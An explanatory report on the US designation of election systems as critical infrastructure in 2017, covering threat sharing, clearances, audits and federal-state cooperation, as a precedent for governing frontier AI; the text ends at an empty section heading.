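# What designating election systems as critical infrastructure suggests for governing frontier AI

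## What does a critical infrastructure designation do, and how did elections get one?

Critical infrastructure is the US government's legal term for systems so vital that losing them would severely damage the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added election systems to this category, a step called designation, which made federal security help available to the state and local offices that run American elections. In 2026 some people want the government to do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, the companies that build them, or the data centres and chips they run on. Elections are the best-documented recent case of a new class of systems joining the category, and that case now includes a withdrawal of the federal help.

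### The legal definition

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, a section of the USA PATRIOT Act that followed the 11 September attacks. The definition, now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c (*Critical infrastructures protection*), covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these.

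The wording covers databases as well as dams, whether a county, a company or a federal agency owns them. But the harm has to come from losing the system. A system that does damage by working as built falls outside the test, which matters when considering an AI model for designation.

Besides defining critical infrastructure, the section contains some findings, sets a policy of public-private partnership, and establishes a federal centre for modelling infrastructure failures, for which Congress authorised $20 million in fiscal year 2002. It does not list sectors or set out a procedure for designating one. Presidents have created the system of sectors by directive, building on the section.

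The term "critical infrastructure" soon proved broad in practice. After DHS asked states to nominate assets for a national database, the list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Congress then told DHS to set priorities, and by May 2021 the priority list had shrunk to 1,404 assets, with 88 in the top tier. A sector designation is separate from that list of individual assets. It covers a whole class of systems at once and doesn't establish which of them matter most.

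### Sectors, lead agencies and councils

There are 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, dams, financial services, communications and information technology. President Obama identified them in Presidential Policy Directive 21 on 12 February 2013 and gave each a lead federal agency, now called a Sector Risk Management Agency. The Treasury leads for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. DHS leads or co-leads ten sectors.

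On 30 April 2024, President Biden replaced the 2013 directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). He made the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, the national coordinator for all the sectors. He also ordered a list of "systemically important entities", the owners and operators whose failure would cause further failures across the country.

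NSM-22 appears to remain in force, but it is under a review whose outcome has not been published. On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Advisor 180 days, until September 2025, to review it and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not find a public copy of the new resilience strategy that was meant to guide the changes, and could not tell whether the advisor had delivered any recommendations. No replacement has surfaced since.

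Two kinds of body do most of a sector's day-to-day work. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings about threats and shares them among its members. The sector deals with its lead agency through a pair of coordinating councils, one of government officials and one of private companies.

For nearly twenty years the councils met under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework that DHS set up in 2006. CIPAC mainly served to exempt them from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which otherwise requires groups that advise the government to meet publicly. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official explains that the exemption let councils meet privately and at short notice, pick members for expertise rather than balance, and skip public record-keeping. Freedom of information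 law still applied to the documents, though people often assume it didn't. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025 and set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026.

An ISAC can exist without a designation. Space companies founded one in 2019, although space is not a designated sector and bills to make it one, introduced in two successive Congresses, have not become law. A designated sector can also lose its ISAC. The food and agriculture sector's first ISAC, which dated from 2002, closed in 2008 because too few companies used it. So when an ISAC appears soon after a designation, the timing is weak evidence that the designation produced it.

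### What a designation changes, and what it leaves alone

Jeh Johnson, the Secretary of Homeland Security, designated election systems as critical infrastructure in the last weeks of the Obama administration. *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (Johnson, 2017) describes four changes the designation made. Election systems became a priority in the National Infrastructure Protection Plan, the DHS master plan for all sectors. DHS could put election offices ahead of others for cybersecurity help, but only if they asked for it. Federal officials could talk more frankly with election offices about vulnerabilities. The United States also signaled to other governments that election systems were among the things it protects.

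The designation let officials keep information from the public when federal, state, local and private partners met to discuss election security. DHS could also grant security clearances to people who needed to see detailed threat reports. Abdollah (2017), reporting for the Associated Press in *State election systems to get more federal aid for security*, described both measures and noted the drawback of some secrecy in a process that Americans expect to be open.

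The value of the international signal is harder to judge. The Obama administration had proposed that countries not attack each other's critical infrastructure online in peacetime, and the designation put elections in that category. The US could also sanction anyone whose attack took down an election system. But about a week earlier, President Obama had widened the sanctions order to cover anyone "interfering with or undermining election processes or institutions", so the designation mostly gave him a second ground for sanctions he could already impose.

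Johnson also said the designation would not mean a "federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion". Election offices did not have to take part in anything. DHS gained no power to inspect a county's voting machines or set security standards for them, and its services remained free and available only on request.

A designation also comes with no funding. Lead agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in 2023 that they had "limited or no dedicated resources" for the role. DHS paid for its free election services from its own budget. Federal grants for new voting equipment came separately from the Election Assistance Commission, under the Help America Vote Act of 2002. Both the services and the grants could have existed without the designation, and either could end while it remained in place.

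Some critical infrastructure sectors face binding security rules, but these mostly rest on laws separate from the designation. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report incidents and assess their risks. The order relied on powers that Congress had given the agency in the Homeland Security Act and that the agency had not used for years.

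The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. In its draft rule of April 2024, CISA proposed to decide who must report partly by sector, drawing on plans that the sectors had written voluntarily years earlier. DHS was still inviting comments on the draft in early 2026. Johnson's promise was accurate about the designation itself, but it could not prevent a later Congress from attaching duties to it.

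### Who runs American elections

States run elections in the United States, including those for president and Congress, and delegate most of the work to local offices. Congress has constitutional authority over some aspects of elections and has used it on matters such as voter registration and racial discrimination, but it has never created a federal body to administer the vote. GAO's *Election Security* (2020) counts about 10,300 local jurisdictions that do this work, while CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2020) gives the number as "nearly 9,000".

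Counties run elections in some states and municipalities in others. Some states keep one central voter registration database, some gather records from local systems, and some combine the two. In most states local officials choose and buy the voting machines, and many election offices rely on private vendors to program ballots, maintain registration software or report results. The federal role is advisory. The Election Assistance Commission writes voluntary guidelines for voting systems and oversees the testing and certification of equipment against them.

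Johnson's assurance in 2017 that states would keep control of elections conceded little, because DHS had no power to run elections before the designation and gained none from it. Without that power, federal officials could only persuade election offices, one at a time, to follow their security advice. Many of those offices were short of staff and money, and CISA noted that they often looked to the federal government for resources.

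### From the 2016 intrusions to the 2017 statement

In the months before the November 2016 election, hackers targeted the voter registration systems of more than 20 states, and state officials learned the full extent late. DHS was already working with election officials by then through its Election Infrastructure Cybersecurity Working Group, whose members included Brian Kemp, Georgia's secretary of state and a leading opponent of designation. Some federal help would therefore have reached the states even without designation. Johnson implicitly conceded this when he presented the designation as a way to make election systems a priority "on a more formal and enduring basis".

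On 6 January 2017 US intelligence agencies released a declassified report on the Russian operation. They concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the presidential election, and that Russian intelligence had gained and kept access to parts of several state or local election boards. None of those systems counted votes. Federal investigators later found that Russian military officers had also targeted companies that supply election software, and the Senate intelligence committee reported in 2019 that the activity against state and local systems had begun by 2014 and continued into at least 2017.

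Johnson announced the designation the same day. He had reviewed the idea for months and had told state officials on a conference call the day before that it was likely. His statement acknowledged that many of them opposed it. They feared a federal takeover of elections, according to Votebeat (2026). This kind of designation did not legally require their agreement, a vote in Congress or the president's signature. The secretary formally had only to consult the president's homeland security adviser first. Johnson could therefore act quickly two weeks before a change of administration, but the designation did not have Congress's endorsement.

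He made elections a subsector of Government Facilities rather than creating a seventeenth sector. That sector already covered buildings and other assets that federal, state and local governments own or lease. It suited elections because public offices own most of the property used to run them. DHS became the lead agency.

The designation covered the following:

- voter registration databases
- voting machines
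- polling places
- storage facilities for election equipment
- central locations for counting votes
- the other computer systems that officials use to manage an election and to report and display results

Later guidance set out the exclusions. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) excluded campaigns, political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections) and any other election-related group outside state and local government in *Election Security*, an archived web page. In 2020, CISA also excluded parties, candidates, voters, the media, and the electricity and telephone networks that polling places depend on. DHS left the list of covered systems open-ended, with the phrase "includes but is not limited to", but stated the exclusions without qualification.

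The designation separated the machinery of voting from the political argument around it. The Russian intrusions into election offices fell within the new subsector, but the influence campaign that the intelligence agencies had described in the same report did not, because it targeted voters and candidates.

Elections had no government coordinating council until October 2017, nine months after Johnson's statement. State and local officials held 24 of its 27 voting seats, which partly answered the fear of a takeover. A council for vendors followed in February 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, elections were still a critical infrastructure subsector in March 2026, a year after the administration began cutting related services.

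### Timeline

- January 2017: Johnson designates election infrastructure as a subsector of Government Facilities.
- 2018: The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, runs a new ISAC for election offices, the EI-ISAC, with DHS funding. In November Congress turns an existing DHS directorate into CISA, which takes over as lead agency for elections.
- March 2025: The Trump administration cancels funding for the EI-ISAC, and a week later DHS ends CIPAC.
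- September 2026: CISA publishes an election security plan 40 days before the midterm elections. The Homeland Security secretary had promised it by mid-August, as the Associated Press reported in a story by Swenson (2026), in *US cybersecurity agency releases election infrastructure plan 40 days before midterms*.
- November 2026: The midterms take place. The New York Times reports the day before that CISA will be "largely absent", in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

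## Did election officials get better threat information?

State election officials got far better warnings after 2017 than they had in 2016. The evidence is weaker for the county and town offices that do most of the work of running elections, because fewer than a third of them had joined the new warning network when federal auditors counted its members in 2019 and 2020. Part of that network was older than the designation, since DHS was already supporting an ISAC for state and local governments in 2016, which sent some of that year's alerts.

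### What states heard in 2016

The first known Russian breach of a state election system in 2016 was in Illinois. On 23 June attackers got into the voter registration database by SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form). Staff noticed on 12 July, when traffic on the server jumped, and took the registration site offline the next day. The attackers reached up to 200,000 voter records, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), whose first volume is the fullest public record of who knew what and when.

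On 15 August Johnson held a conference call with election officials from all 50 states. He urged them to pay attention to their security, but said there was no specific or credible threat to the election system. Illinois had shut down its site a month earlier. Johnson later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he didn't think he had known about Illinois when he made the call, but he wasn't certain.

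Three days after the call, the FBI sent technical staff in the states an alert listing IP addresses it had linked to the Illinois attack. Staff could block those addresses and search their logs for them. The alert did not attribute the attack to Russia or anyone else. The FBI allowed recipients to share it only inside their own organisation and with people who directly needed it.

The alert moved slowly. In one state, which the senators called State 2 to protect its identity, the election office received it on 24 August from the national association of secretaries of state. The office forwarded the addresses to the counties on 26 August, eight days after the FBI had sent them out. The list was still useful to one organisation in the state, whose name is redacted in the published account. It found that a listed address had scanned its systems, then found signs of an intrusion and called the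 FBI.

But most recipients had no reason to treat the list as urgent, because thousands of suspect addresses probe state networks all the time. Very few state IT directors mentioned the alert to election officials. In mid-October the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), the existing body for state and local governments, sent IT directors another list of addresses, again without connecting them to a foreign government. DHS and the FBI also issued bulletins that month in which many of the addresses had nothing to do with Russia. DHS staff told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they were deliberately over-reporting out of caution.

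Information also flowed poorly from the states to the federal government. After the August alert, DHS and the MS-ISAC asked states to check their logs for the listed addresses. The replies, along with data from the MS-ISAC's existing network sensors, identified 20 more states, which is roughly where the well-known figure of 21 targeted states comes from. That figure depended almost entirely on states searching their own records, so a state that searched carelessly could have been missed. DHS later concluded that Russian hackers had probably scanned all 50 states. One state that sent in its logs for analysis told the senators that it never got a reply.

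Federal officials remembered a more active effort. Jeanette Manfra, a senior DHS official, testified that the department had held calls with the top election officials of all 50 states in August, September and October. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said that by Election Day all but one state had accepted at least a free scan of its systems. Both accounts can be true, because states had plenty of contact with DHS but got very little explanation of why this threat differed from any other. Some of the reticence was deliberate. Officials worried that loud public warnings would spread the doubts that Russia wanted to sow about the election.

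### When the affected states were told

DHS told the public about the 21 states before it had told all of their election officials. DHS witnesses gave the number at a Senate hearing on 21 June 2017, and many state election officials learned only then, or from press reports, that Russia was behind the scanning. When senators asked whether the affected states knew, Manfra answered that the "owners of the systems" did. Asked about the election officials in those states, she said she would have to get back to the senators.

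That answer explains much of the failure. DHS and the FBI had at first handled the intrusions like attacks on a private company, where they would naturally call the network's owner. In state government, the network's owner and the person responsible for the election can work in different offices. The head of the elections board in Illinois, a direct victim, testified at the same hearing that nobody had definitively told him Russia was responsible, although DHS was highly confident of it.

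On 22 September 2017, federal officials phoned election officials in every state to formally tell them whether anyone had targeted their systems. The Intercept (2017) reported that the Associated Press then identified the 21 targeted states, and that in most cases officials had seen only preparatory activity such as scanning. SecurityWeek's *DHS Notifies States Targeted by Russia in Election Hacks* said the department had "finally" told the states.

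The calls came 400 days after the FBI's August alert, about a year after DHS had settled on the figure of 21, and more than eight months after the designation. So the designation alone had not fixed the warning system, and elections still had no ISAC of their own.

Russian military intelligence had breached election systems in State 2, and DHS notified counties there of a possible intrusion in June 2017. Even so, that December the state's secretary of state and election director told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that there had "never" been an attack on their systems.

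### How a warning travelled after 2018

The EI-ISAC opened in February 2018. Election offices, their associations and the contractors who ran their computer systems could join for free. It was created because an attacker who tries one county will often try others, and a county clerk cannot see what is happening in the next state. Norden told members of Congress that the EI-ISAC's monitoring gave every participant a view of patterns across the country (*Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, 2026). He works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute that has campaigned to restore the federal help, but auditors described the system in much the same terms.

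If someone probed a county's voter registration site from an unfamiliar IP address, county staff might notice and report it to CISA's operations centre, which collected reports of suspected attacks from state and local offices. A network sensor might flag it, or the FBI or an intelligence agency might already know the address from another case.

CISA analysts then examined the report and compared it with other attempts on election systems. This took time because CISA preferred to finish its forensic work and have a full picture before sharing anything. The DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis instead sent out short reports as quickly as possible, at the lowest classification possible. An election office might therefore hear about the same event twice, weeks apart, from two parts of the same department. The DHS inspector general's audit, *DHS Has Secured the Nation's Election Systems, but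 Work Remains* (2020), attributed some complaints about duplicate information to these different approaches.

CISA passed the warning to the EI-ISAC, which emailed it to members. The centre sent 263 alerts between its founding and September 2019, or about 13 a month, according to GAO. That total includes routine weekly emails and a monthly "spotlight" that explained one security term and why it mattered to election offices. Members could also submit suspicious files for analysis and call a 24-hour security desk.

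Someone at the county then had to read the email, understand it and get the address blocked. In a small office, that person might be a clerk with no technical training. On election days, officials could also use live chat rooms on a DHS network to see problems in other states as they came up.

In 2018 DHS also dealt with the question that Manfra had been unable to answer. It set up a written protocol for notifying election officials of threats and incidents. *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019), an earlier DHS OIG audit, describes it. The protocol needed no new law, and DHS could have written one in 2016. The designation did help election offices report to DHS, because they could now send details of their weaknesses as protected critical infrastructure information, which is exempt from federal and state public records laws.

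### What the sensors added

The EI-ISAC's sensors, called Albert, monitored an office's network traffic and raised an alert when it matched a signature, which is a pattern typical of a known attack. The signatures came from commercial suppliers, the centre's own research and government information about advanced attackers. This method works well against attackers who reuse tools or addresses, as the Russian hackers did in 2016, but poorly against attacks that nobody has described yet.

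Sensor coverage grew quickly. In July 2018, sensors covered election systems in 35 states and 23 counties. By the end of that year, more than 100 sensors in over 40 states covered systems that served about 90 percent of registered voters, according to CISA's reply to the DHS OIG audit. State 2 used the sensors in nearly all its counties.

A case from 2018 suggests that reports were also coming in faster. On 24 August officials detected several unsuccessful attempts to break into Vermont's online voter registration system, including seven SQL injections of the kind that had worked in Illinois. By 11 October DHS had described the incident in a national assessment of threats to election systems and credited "proactive sharing by state and local election officials" for much of what it knew. In 2016, by contrast, DHS had needed the states to search their old logs.

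In the same assessment, DHS noted a growing volume of malicious activity in 2018 but had no complete record of earlier years for comparison. It could not tell how much of the growth came from new attacks and how much from better detection.

### How many local offices the alerts reached

All 50 states joined the EI-ISAC in its first year, but local offices were slower to join. The shares below are based on GAO's figure of about 10,300 local election jurisdictions.

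| Date of count | Local members | Share of 10,300 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2018 | 849 | 8% | DHS OIG |
| End of 2018 | 1,384 | 13% | GAO |
| November 2019 | 2,267 | 22% | GAO |
| 2020 | more than 2,300 | 22% | DHS OIG |

After nearly two years of free service, roughly four in five local offices had not signed up. The share depends on what counts as a jurisdiction. CISA counted 7,997 in September 2020, which would raise the last figure to 29 percent. Membership also appears to have stalled after November 2019, but that may be only because the inspector general's figure dates from the audit's fieldwork, months before publication.

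These counts were more than four years old when the federal money stopped in March 2025, so they are a weak guide to membership at that point. The final share was probably higher than 22 percent, because membership was free and had been growing.

Counting offices also understates how many voters were covered. The smallest towns have a few hundred registered voters, while the largest jurisdiction has more than 4.7 million. If the big counties joined first, which seems likely, the 22 percent of offices that had joined served a good deal more than 22 percent of voters. A single sensor on a statewide registration database covers everyone listed in it. By 2019, the network could monitor the systems behind most of the country's voter rolls, but most local offices were not receiving its alerts directly. Some would have heard from their state. Two of the eight states that GAO interviewed encouraged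 or required their local offices to join.

Membership is a weak measure because it shows only that an office signed up for the emails, not whether anyone there read them or changed a setting in response.

### Clearances and classified briefings

Of all the parts of the system, the designation made the most difference to security clearances, which it opened to election officials. A 2013 executive order had already required DHS to speed up clearances for people who run critical infrastructure.

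State election officials got security clearances slowly. The DHS OIG reported that by July 2018, a year and a half after the designation, DHS had cleared 87 of the 100 eligible officials. Only 43 of them had full clearances, which took four months on average and nine at most. The other 44 had interim clearances, which took about two months. Four DHS employees were processing these requests along with those of some 5,000 other people in state, local and tribal government. To fill the gap, DHS used one-day "read-ins", which let an official without a clearance hear a particular briefing.

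The harder problem was acting on a briefing. A secretary of state might learn in a classified briefing that an IP address was hostile, but could not tell the person able to block it, who was usually a network administrator without a clearance. The address had to be declassified first, and DHS could not do that if another agency had classified it. State officials said the wait could exceed two weeks, and an attacker can change addresses much faster than that.

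Many people who attended the briefings also learned little from them. DHS gave 97 briefings to state and territorial officials and 193 to local officials before the 2018 elections. Officials in two of the eight states GAO interviewed said the briefings gave them useful context. Officials in two others had heard nothing that was not already public, and officials in another state learned from news reports of a serious problem that may have involved their state. One federal official told the DHS OIG that he could not think of "a single thing in a classified briefing" that he hadn't read in the media.

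In the autumn of 2019, CISA got around some of these obstacles by having two private cybersecurity firms brief election officials by webinar. The firms used their own unclassified research, so officials didn't need a clearance or a trip to a secure building. Of the ideas for dealing with clearances, this is probably the most transferable to frontier AI, and it did not depend on the critical infrastructure designation.

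### What the audits measured

GAO's 2020 audit is the most favourable of the official reviews. GAO interviewed election officials in eight states, chosen for variety in region and in how elections are run. It also interviewed officials from the largest local jurisdiction in three of those states, picked at random. Officials in seven states were very satisfied with CISA's help and those in the eighth were somewhat satisfied. Officials in all eight states spoke well of the information from the EI-ISAC, and those in six said CISA's work had improved their understanding of the threats.

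The sample is small, and GAO warned that its results do not generalise. It also over-represents the offices most likely to be satisfied. States had dedicated contacts at CISA, and the largest county in a state is more likely than most to have technical staff who can use an alert. Even so, one of the three large local offices found the EI-ISAC's emails too general to help. The sample included no small counties or towns, which make up most of the 10,300 offices.

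The DHS inspector general's two audits were more critical. In 2020 the auditors interviewed 37 of CISA's regional advisers and directors, who dealt with election offices day to day. Eight said the threat information was over-classified, eight said the briefings did not suit the audience, and seven said officials could get the same information from public sources. Five said officials who attended briefings could not pass the contents on to the IT staff and county clerks who had to fix the problem. Each complaint came from about a fifth of those interviewed or fewer, but these employees were criticising their own agency's product, which makes them credible. In the same audit, ten of eleven state officials said DHS was doing more outreach than before.

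The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed the 2018 effort under a DHS contract and found that classified briefings did not always include advice officials could act on, or come with an unclassified version for colleagues. CISA's own review of the 2018 midterms reported that its staff were confused about which threat information was accurate and current, because the agency had no single system for tracking it.

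The auditors counted members, alerts and briefings, and asked some officials whether they were satisfied. A better measure would be the time from when someone detects an attack to when the last exposed county blocks it. Only a few partial figures exist, such as the eight days in State 2 in 2016 and the two weeks or more for declassification in 2018, and they are not enough to show a trend.

### The Iranian emails of 2020 and the fake videos of 2024

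Federal officials became much faster at publicly naming foreign attackers. In 2016, they first publicly tied the activity against state election systems to Russia on 29 December, more than four months after the FBI's August alert and seven weeks after the vote.

On 20 October 2020 voters in Florida and several other states began receiving threatening emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, telling them to vote for Donald Trump. The next evening the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the FBI announced that Iran had sent them. In an advisory on 30 October, CISA and the FBI reported that Iranian hackers had started scanning state election websites on 20 September and had obtained voter data from at least one state. The advisory came nearly six weeks after the scanning began, though still four days before the election.

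The pattern was similar in 2024. On 24 October a video spread online that seemed to show someone destroying mail ballots marked for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials called it a fake the same day, and the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributed it to Russian actors the next day. A week later, the three agencies took about a day to attribute another video to Russian actors, in which a man claimed to be a Haitian immigrant voting several times in Georgia.

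Officials were more willing to speak in these cases than in 2016, when they hesitated for fear that a public warning would serve Russia's aims. But these cases are a poor test of the warning network, because anyone could see the emails and videos, while the 2016 scanning was hidden in server logs. In Bucks County, the local office spotted the fake before the federal agencies spoke, and it learned from them who was responsible. The FBI and the intelligence agencies can make such attributions whether or not elections are designated critical infrastructure.

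In 2024 election offices also faced physical threats, which the network had not been designed mainly to address. Norden testified that more than 200 bomb threats targeted polling places on and after Election Day, and that the FBI investigated those that appeared to come from abroad. Four years earlier the DHS OIG had criticised CISA's election plans for focusing on computer attacks and giving too little attention to physical ones. CISA officials replied that they saw internet-connected systems as the biggest risk and that intelligence about physical threats was uncommon.

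## Did federal, state and local officials work together better?

In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, which represents state election officials, voted to oppose the designation. In October 2020, days before a presidential election, it publicly credited CISA for its help. Several audits document that state officials came to work closely with the federal agencies. It is harder to tell how far this cooperation reached county and town offices. CISA was also often late with its plans.

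### The two councils

The subsector's government council first met on 14 October 2017. State and local officials held all but three of its votes. DHS, which many states feared would take over their elections, had one vote, and the chair and vice chair of the Election Assistance Commission had the other two. The FBI and several other federal bodies took part without voting. A five-member executive committee handled business between meetings. One of its members was the president of the secretaries of state's association, which had led the opposition to the designation.

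The council could not order an election office to do anything, but it could settle procedures, which nobody had done before the 2016 election. In July 2018 it approved its first substantive document, the notification protocol, which tells state and local officials how, when and to whom to report an incident. The vendors' council adopted its own version that October. The government council also helped CISA create the EI-ISAC, and in May 2018 it advised states on how to spend the $380 million in election grants that Congress had just approved.

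DHS had a strategic plan for the subsector in 2018, but DHS OIG found that it had no milestones for judging progress. The two councils wrote the 2020 version together and reported the status of each activity. Nobody had yet built the online training for election officials, and a planned research group did not yet exist. Officials had trouble using the DHS information-sharing network, so most warnings still passed from federal to state to local offices through informal channels. CISA and the councils said in the plan that they were still exploring how to measure the effect of this voluntary work on risk.

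The councils were most useful in urgent situations. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, they formed a joint working group of officials and vendors. In spring 2020, election offices received guidance on ballot drop boxes, signature checks, and printing and mailing many more ballots than usual. The guidance was voluntary and had little to do with hacking, but the councils already had the right people in contact with each other.

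Voting machine makers and other election companies joined through the private council, which had 29 members by November 2019. Their representatives could apply for security clearances. In August 2018 the companies also got their own threat-sharing group inside the information technology industry's ISAC. The major manufacturers published a white paper in August 2019 on how outside researchers could report flaws in their products, but they were still developing the reporting programme when the 2020 plan came out. The only mandatory reporting rule for manufacturers that the plan mentions comes from the Election Assistance Commission's certification programme, not from the designation. Many smaller vendors had yet to take part in the council.

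### Advisers in the field

Most election offices dealt with the federal government through a CISA regional adviser. In November 2019, CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisers and 100 physical security advisers for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, up from 12 and 90 the year before. The advisers told officials which free services they could request and inspected the places where counties store voting machines. Teams at headquarters did the more advanced technical testing.

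There were too few advisers for the job. If local election offices had been divided evenly, each of the 24 cybersecurity advisers would have had about 430, on top of hospitals, dams and chemical plants. One physical security adviser covered six states. Some advisers told DHS OIG that they also had to run active-shooter training after school shootings and prepare for events such as the Super Bowl.

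CISA gave election offices priority, as Johnson had promised in 2017, and by September 2019 it was putting their requests ahead of those from every other sector. Even so, DHS OIG judged that 42 of the 79 cybersecurity assessments it could date had taken too long to meet the requesting office's needs. One secretary of state asked in October 2017 for a test of whether staff would fall for malicious emails. CISA began the test in June 2018 and finished it in January 2019, two months after the midterm elections.

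Route Fifty's *Can CISA deliver nationwide election security?* reported that CISA spent most of 2017 and 2018 winning over the states and then turned to local offices. Among the services that GAO counted, the one that reached the most local offices was a customised "Last Mile" poster listing their election systems, the risks to them and the steps to take. By November 2019 CISA had given the poster to 1,202 local jurisdictions, about 12 percent of the total. Over the same two years it provided continuous vulnerability scanning to local offices 161 times and in-depth risk assessments 20 times. A poster can remind a clerk to turn on two-step login, but it involves little cooperation between CISA and the local office.

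### The national exercises

CISA also held exercises called Tabletop the Vote, in which officials talked through a simulated crisis. The first, in August 2018, drew 44 states, the District of Columbia and 16 federal bodies. The second, in June 2019, drew 47 states and the District. Each lasted three days, and officials could join by video from their own offices.

In a single election, the 2019 scenario combined phishing emails to election staff, disrupted voter registration systems, attacks on election websites, malware in election management software, trouble with mail voting and false stories on social media. Participants had to work out whom to call and who would speak to the public.

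Officials in five of the eight states that GAO interviewed said the exercises gave them important information. Four said the exercises had built relationships within their own state, and three said they had built relationships with federal agencies. Bringing a state's election director, IT department and counties together may therefore have been as useful as involving federal agencies. Four states had run similar exercises of their own or planned to.

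Some of this would have happened without the designation. Harvard's Belfer Center started an election security project in the summer of 2017, staffed by experts and about 30 students. It worked with 44 states, wrote security playbooks and ran tabletop exercises for election officials. According to CISA, many states modelled their own exercises on Harvard's.

### What officials told the auditors

Officials in five of the eight states also told GAO that their relationship with CISA had improved markedly since early 2017, and none said it had got worse. One official said CISA seemed to be working honestly to earn the states' trust. GAO did not ask every state the same questions, so officials in the other three may have held the same view without being asked about it.

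Later interviews had similar results. In 2020 DHS OIG asked 11 state election officials whether DHS had a positive working relationship with the states. Nine said yes, and the auditors recorded no answer for the other two. In 2024 DHS OIG interviewed state and local officials in 13 states, who largely praised CISA's expertise and technical assessments, according to CyberScoop's *OIG audit calls for more clarity from CISA, DHS on disinformation mission*.

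These groups are also small, so, like GAO's interviews, they provide good evidence that state offices were satisfied but weak evidence of what the typical county clerk thought.

Officials' actions are more persuasive. Five of the eight states in the GAO audit were urging their local offices to ask CISA for help, and officials in three said the agency's work helped them reassure voters or promote election security. When the inspector general criticised CISA's election work in October 2020, the head of the state election directors' association said the audit did not show "how far the relationship between the election community and CISA has come", according to CyberScoop's *CISA chief rips IG report, touts election security efforts*. Election officials had their own reasons to dislike bad news about security just before a vote, but they had little need to defend a federal agency against its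 own auditors.

### Late plans and unclear responsibilities

CISA meant to finish its strategic and operations plans for the 2020 elections by January of that year. When GAO published its audit on 6 February, both were unfinished, and the presidential primaries were starting that month. One CISA region had already gone ahead with its own strategy. CISA blamed a reorganisation and a shortage of staff. It completed both plans later in February, weeks late, which left it less time to act on them.

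DHS took even longer to carry out part of the designation itself. One of the four changes Johnson announced in 2017 was that elections would be a priority in the National Infrastructure Protection Plan. By July 2020, DHS had still not revised the 2013 plan to include elections. CISA expected to finish an update in 2021, but in 2024, more than seven years after the designation, the inspector general again found that DHS had not updated critical plans to cover election security.

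Leadership turnover explains part of this. DHS had two secretaries in the first year of the Trump administration and two more acting secretaries after April 2019. The post of CISA's head was vacant until June 2018. In May 2020, a year and a half after Congress created CISA, the agency could not give auditors an approved organisation chart. State officials in the interviews seem not to have minded much, probably because they judged CISA by whether its staff responded when they called.

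Officials had more reason to worry about what would happen in an actual attack. CISA and RAND each reviewed the 2018 elections, and GAO summarises both reviews. RAND's, by Benjamin Boudreaux, Quentin Hodgson and Edward Chan, drew on DHS staff, the EI-ISAC, vendors and the associations of state officials. The reviews found that it was unclear what CISA could do if an attack used up a state's own resources, and that CISA's field staff had little they could provide quickly on Election Day. After polls closed on the East Coast, headquarters sent regional staff too little information, even though people further west were still voting.

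RAND also found that CISA had no method for deciding which jurisdictions faced the most risk and should get help first. By November 2019 the draft strategic plan addressed only three of RAND's criticisms, those about countering disinformation, supporting campaigns and reaching local offices. Many local offices had no incident response plan either. In a serious attack, a county without a plan might have called CISA for help when CISA had not settled what it could offer.

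### Why the opponents came round

Mistrust slowed the effort at first. In April and May 2018, state and local officials told the DHS inspector general's office that lack of trust was the main obstacle to asking DHS for help. The help was free, and the Russian scanning had been public knowledge for a year by then.

Officials who changed their minds tend to credit the limits on the federal role. Matt Crane, clerk of Arapahoe County, Colorado, in 2017, had worried that CISA would go too far. He told Votebeat (*Election officials say trust with CISA is broken*, 2026) that the agency's first director, Chris Krebs, and its top election official, Matt Masterson, "did a great job drawing clear lines in the sand". Crane later worked for CISA as a contractor, so he is not neutral. But Denise Merrill, who led the secretaries of state when they opposed the designation, also says the states came to accept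 it as help arrived and they kept control.

Because CISA's help was voluntary, a state could try it at little risk. It could accept one scan, see that no new federal rules followed, and then ask for something bigger. CISA could not require anything, so it had to persuade, and its staff went to state and local officials' conferences year after year. When offices said they had no time for a full assessment, CISA began offering a shorter test that its staff could run remotely.

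The timing fits this account fairly well. Officials were still suspicious in the spring of 2018. The notification protocol, the first national exercise and a new outreach adviser all arrived that year, and most of the states GAO interviewed in 2019 reported a much better relationship. Federal election grants reached the states in the same period, but they came from the Election Assistance Commission, so they don't easily explain why relations with CISA improved. Party politics may have helped too. President Trump's first Homeland Security secretary, John Kelly, affirmed the designation in June 2017, which perhaps made it easier for Republican officials to accept a policy the Obama administration had started. The evidence isn't enough to separate that effect from the effect of the quality of the help.

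### The states that stayed wary

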